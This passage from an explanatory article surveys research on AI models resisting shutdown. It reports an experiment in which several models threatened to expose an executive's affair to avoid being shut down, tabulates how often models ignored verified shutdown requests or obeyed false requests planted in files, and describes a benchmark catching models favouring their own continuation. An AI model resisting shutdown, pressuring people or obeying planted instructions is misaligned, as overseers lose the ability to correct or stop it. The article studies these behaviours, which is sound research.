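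In another experiment, Anthropic put 16 models in charge of email at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to shut them down. Several threatened to reveal his affair. Chin notes that Anthropic had deliberately removed less harmful options and had not seen such behaviour in real use. Chin adds that Anthropic's more recent models do this rarely or never. Quanta Magazine criticises a different test for its leading prompt, which contained an instruction to promote renewable energy at all costs, then a notice that the company was shutting the model down so that it could abandon that goal. A model that resisted could have been protecting the goal it had just been given.

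In the newest tests, reported in *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (October 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and gave the agents a way to verify who was asking. They ran 63,000 trials with seven models, three sets of programming tasks, six kinds of request and ten insertion points in each recording. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of trials, depending on the set of tasks.

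Biyani and colleagues also ran trials in which the models had no way to verify a request, and others in which they planted a false request in a file or query result that the model read during its task. On one set of tasks, the results were:

| Model | Ignored a request it could verify | Ignored a request it couldn't verify | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
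| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be doubt about whether a request is genuine, and a model that stops for anyone isn't necessarily safer. But doubt doesn't explain every failure to comply. In the trials based on real developers' conversations, 61 per cent of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

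### A wish, a means or an imitation

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which an AI could come to preserve itself without anyone intending it. Survival could be a means to its goal, or it could imitate the people whose writing it learned from, who mostly want to live. If a terminal wish can also arise by accident, there are at least three explanations for a model that resists shutdown, and they make different predictions:

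| What testers change | Terminal wish | Means to the task | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cancel the task | Still resists | Stops resisting | Depends on the texts |
| An equally good model will finish it | Still resists | Stops resisting | Depends on the texts |
| They say the shutdown is permanent | May resist more | No change if the task is unaffected | May resist more, as characters in stories do |

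Some of the results fit the idea that agents preserve themselves as a means to other goals. Biyani and colleagues found the least resistance when the request said that the task had been cancelled. But that message didn't tell the model to terminate, so a model that wanted to survive had little to resist. When models gave reasons for carrying on, they often said that the task came first or was nearly finished. Biyani and colleagues don't list a wish to exist as a separate reason, though it could fall under "other". On one set of tasks, the models gave no reason in 52 per cent of the failures. Biyani and colleagues also caution that stated reasons don't establish an agent's underlying motivation.

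Palisade's finding about permanent shutdown fits a terminal wish to survive, or imitation, better than it fits survival as a means. It could still fit survival as a means if the models expected to have more work to do later. Palisade's researchers suggest another explanation, that models learn to work around obstacles because training rewards them for reaching correct answers. Such a model might work around a shutdown without having any view about its own survival.

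A better test would keep the task the same and change only which model survives. *Existential Indifference* describes a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues that comes close to this. A model decides whether to replace an existing system with a new one, playing sometimes the existing system and sometimes the new one. If it stresses the drawbacks of switching in the first role and dismisses the same drawbacks in the second, it is favouring itself. Honest concern about the drawbacks can't explain that difference, but imitation of people could, since people also find reasons to keep their own jobs that they wouldn't accept from a rival.

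It may not always be possible to tell a wish to survive from an imitation of one. Suppose a model gives up as much to survive as a person would, in every situation anyone can devise, including those in which survival serves no other goal. Economists who identify preference with choice would say it prefers to survive. Philosophers who treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice would still want to know whether the model makes such a judgement, and they couldn't learn this from its choices alone.
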